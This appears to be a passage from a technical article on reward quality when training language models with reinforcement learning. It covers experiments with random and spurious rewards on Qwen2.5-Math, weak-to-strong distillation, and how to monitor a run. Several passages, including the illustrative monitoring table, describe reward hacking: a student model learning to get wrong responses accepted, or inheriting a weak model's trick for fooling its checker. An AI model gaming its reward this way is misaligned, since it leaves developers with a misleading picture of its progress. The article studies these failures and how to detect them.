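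Not every false positive leads to this. In one experiment, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. A developer therefore needs to know both how common the errors are and whether the student can find a repeatable way to trigger them.

### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

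| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Random and wrong rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from faulty rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data cutoff.

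Zhu and Kang checked the same dataset and found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct. With truly wrong answers, the model did about as well as with a reward for using the box.

Coin flips contain no information about the answer, so something else must explain that gain. Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that change would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the observed gain. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

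The proposed explanation for why random rewards strengthen a habit is clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a response's probability. Clipping can favor responses that were already likely, even when the rewards average to zero. Training runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain.

Other researchers disagree about the cause:

- **Memorized test questions.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of problems, according to a study that Gupta and Joshi review. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that faulty rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.
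- **Existing ability.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared checkpoints of the same model and found that early ones barely improved under random rewards, while some later ones reached high accuracy.
- **Low starting scores.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with official or standardized results, and argue that understated starting scores inflated the reported gains. The original researchers also found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

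A random reward has J = 0 and no pattern, so it gives the student no wrong rule to learn and no trigger to exploit. Whichever explanation is right, then, the coin-flip result is not evidence that a student can resist a supervisor's mistakes. It does show that a rising test score is weak evidence of a reward's quality. A developer should therefore also train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. If the real reward does no better than these, the test can't show that the real reward taught the student anything. The comparison should include questions written after the models' training data ended and more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

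### Passing on what a weak model learned

A weak model can also supply the reward. In July 2026, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, proposed training a small model with reinforcement learning and passing only the resulting change to a larger student. For each possible next token, the student's reward is

log(weak model's probability after training / its probability before training)

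Suppose the student gives token A a probability of 70% and token B 30%. Training raised the weak model's probability for A from 20% to 40% and lowered its probability for B from 80% to 60%. Copying the trained weak model would reduce the student's probability for A to 40%. The new method instead multiplies the student's probabilities by the weak model's ratios, 2 for A and 0.75 for B. With a KL penalty of 1, this raises the student's probability for A to 86%.

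In the experiments, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and the trained weak model scored 51.3%. Copying the weak model reduced the student's score to about 50%, while passing on the change that training had made to the weak model raised it to 63.1%. The student wrote the responses during its own training, so the weak model's probabilities applied to situations the student meets.

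The subtraction removes mistakes that the weak model made equally often before and after its own training, but not mistakes that training added. If the weak model learned to fool its checker, the change would include that trick, and the student might learn it too. Feng and colleagues did not test this with a deliberately faulty checker.

Training can also move the student too far from situations where the weak model's change is meaningful. In some runs, higher reward came with lower accuracy. Accuracy on two years of AIME problems was 45.6% after training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens, compared with 48.8% with a 2,000-token limit, possibly because the weak model's signal was unreliable late in long responses. The best KL penalty also differed between pairs of models, so a developer would need trusted labels to choose it.

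### What to monitor

A developer using any of these rewards should regularly take a random sample of the student's current responses and have someone judge them without seeing the reward. Suppose this gives the following invented results:

| Step | Responses the reward accepts | Responses that are correct | Wrong responses the reward accepts | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% | 5% | 0 |
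| 200 | 61% | 60% | 10% | 4 |
| 400 | 82% | 62% | 60% | 16 |
| 600 | 95% | 45% | 95% | 36 |

The trusted judgments show that accuracy almost stopped rising after step 200, while the student learned to get wrong responses accepted. A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady progress. Step 400 has the highest accuracy, but step 200 is probably the better place to resume training once the developer has fixed the reward.

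The KL divergence measures how far the student has moved from the starting model, so it is useful for comparing runs that differ in learning rate or length. If accuracy fell beyond a certain distance in one run, a developer can check it more often as the next run approaches that distance. The same limit may not suit another training method, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than choosing the best of several responses did, for a similar gain in reward.

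Responses on which the reward and the trusted judgment differ are the most informative. False positives deserve the most attention, and the developer should check whether they share a phrase, format or length that is becoming more common. If a trick appears in 1% of accepted responses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 5%, a sample of about 60 gives the same chance. Also examining the longest and highest-scoring responses may reveal a trick sooner.

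After repairing the reward, the developer should test it on new responses from the current student. The old responses show only whether the repair removed the tricks the student had already found.
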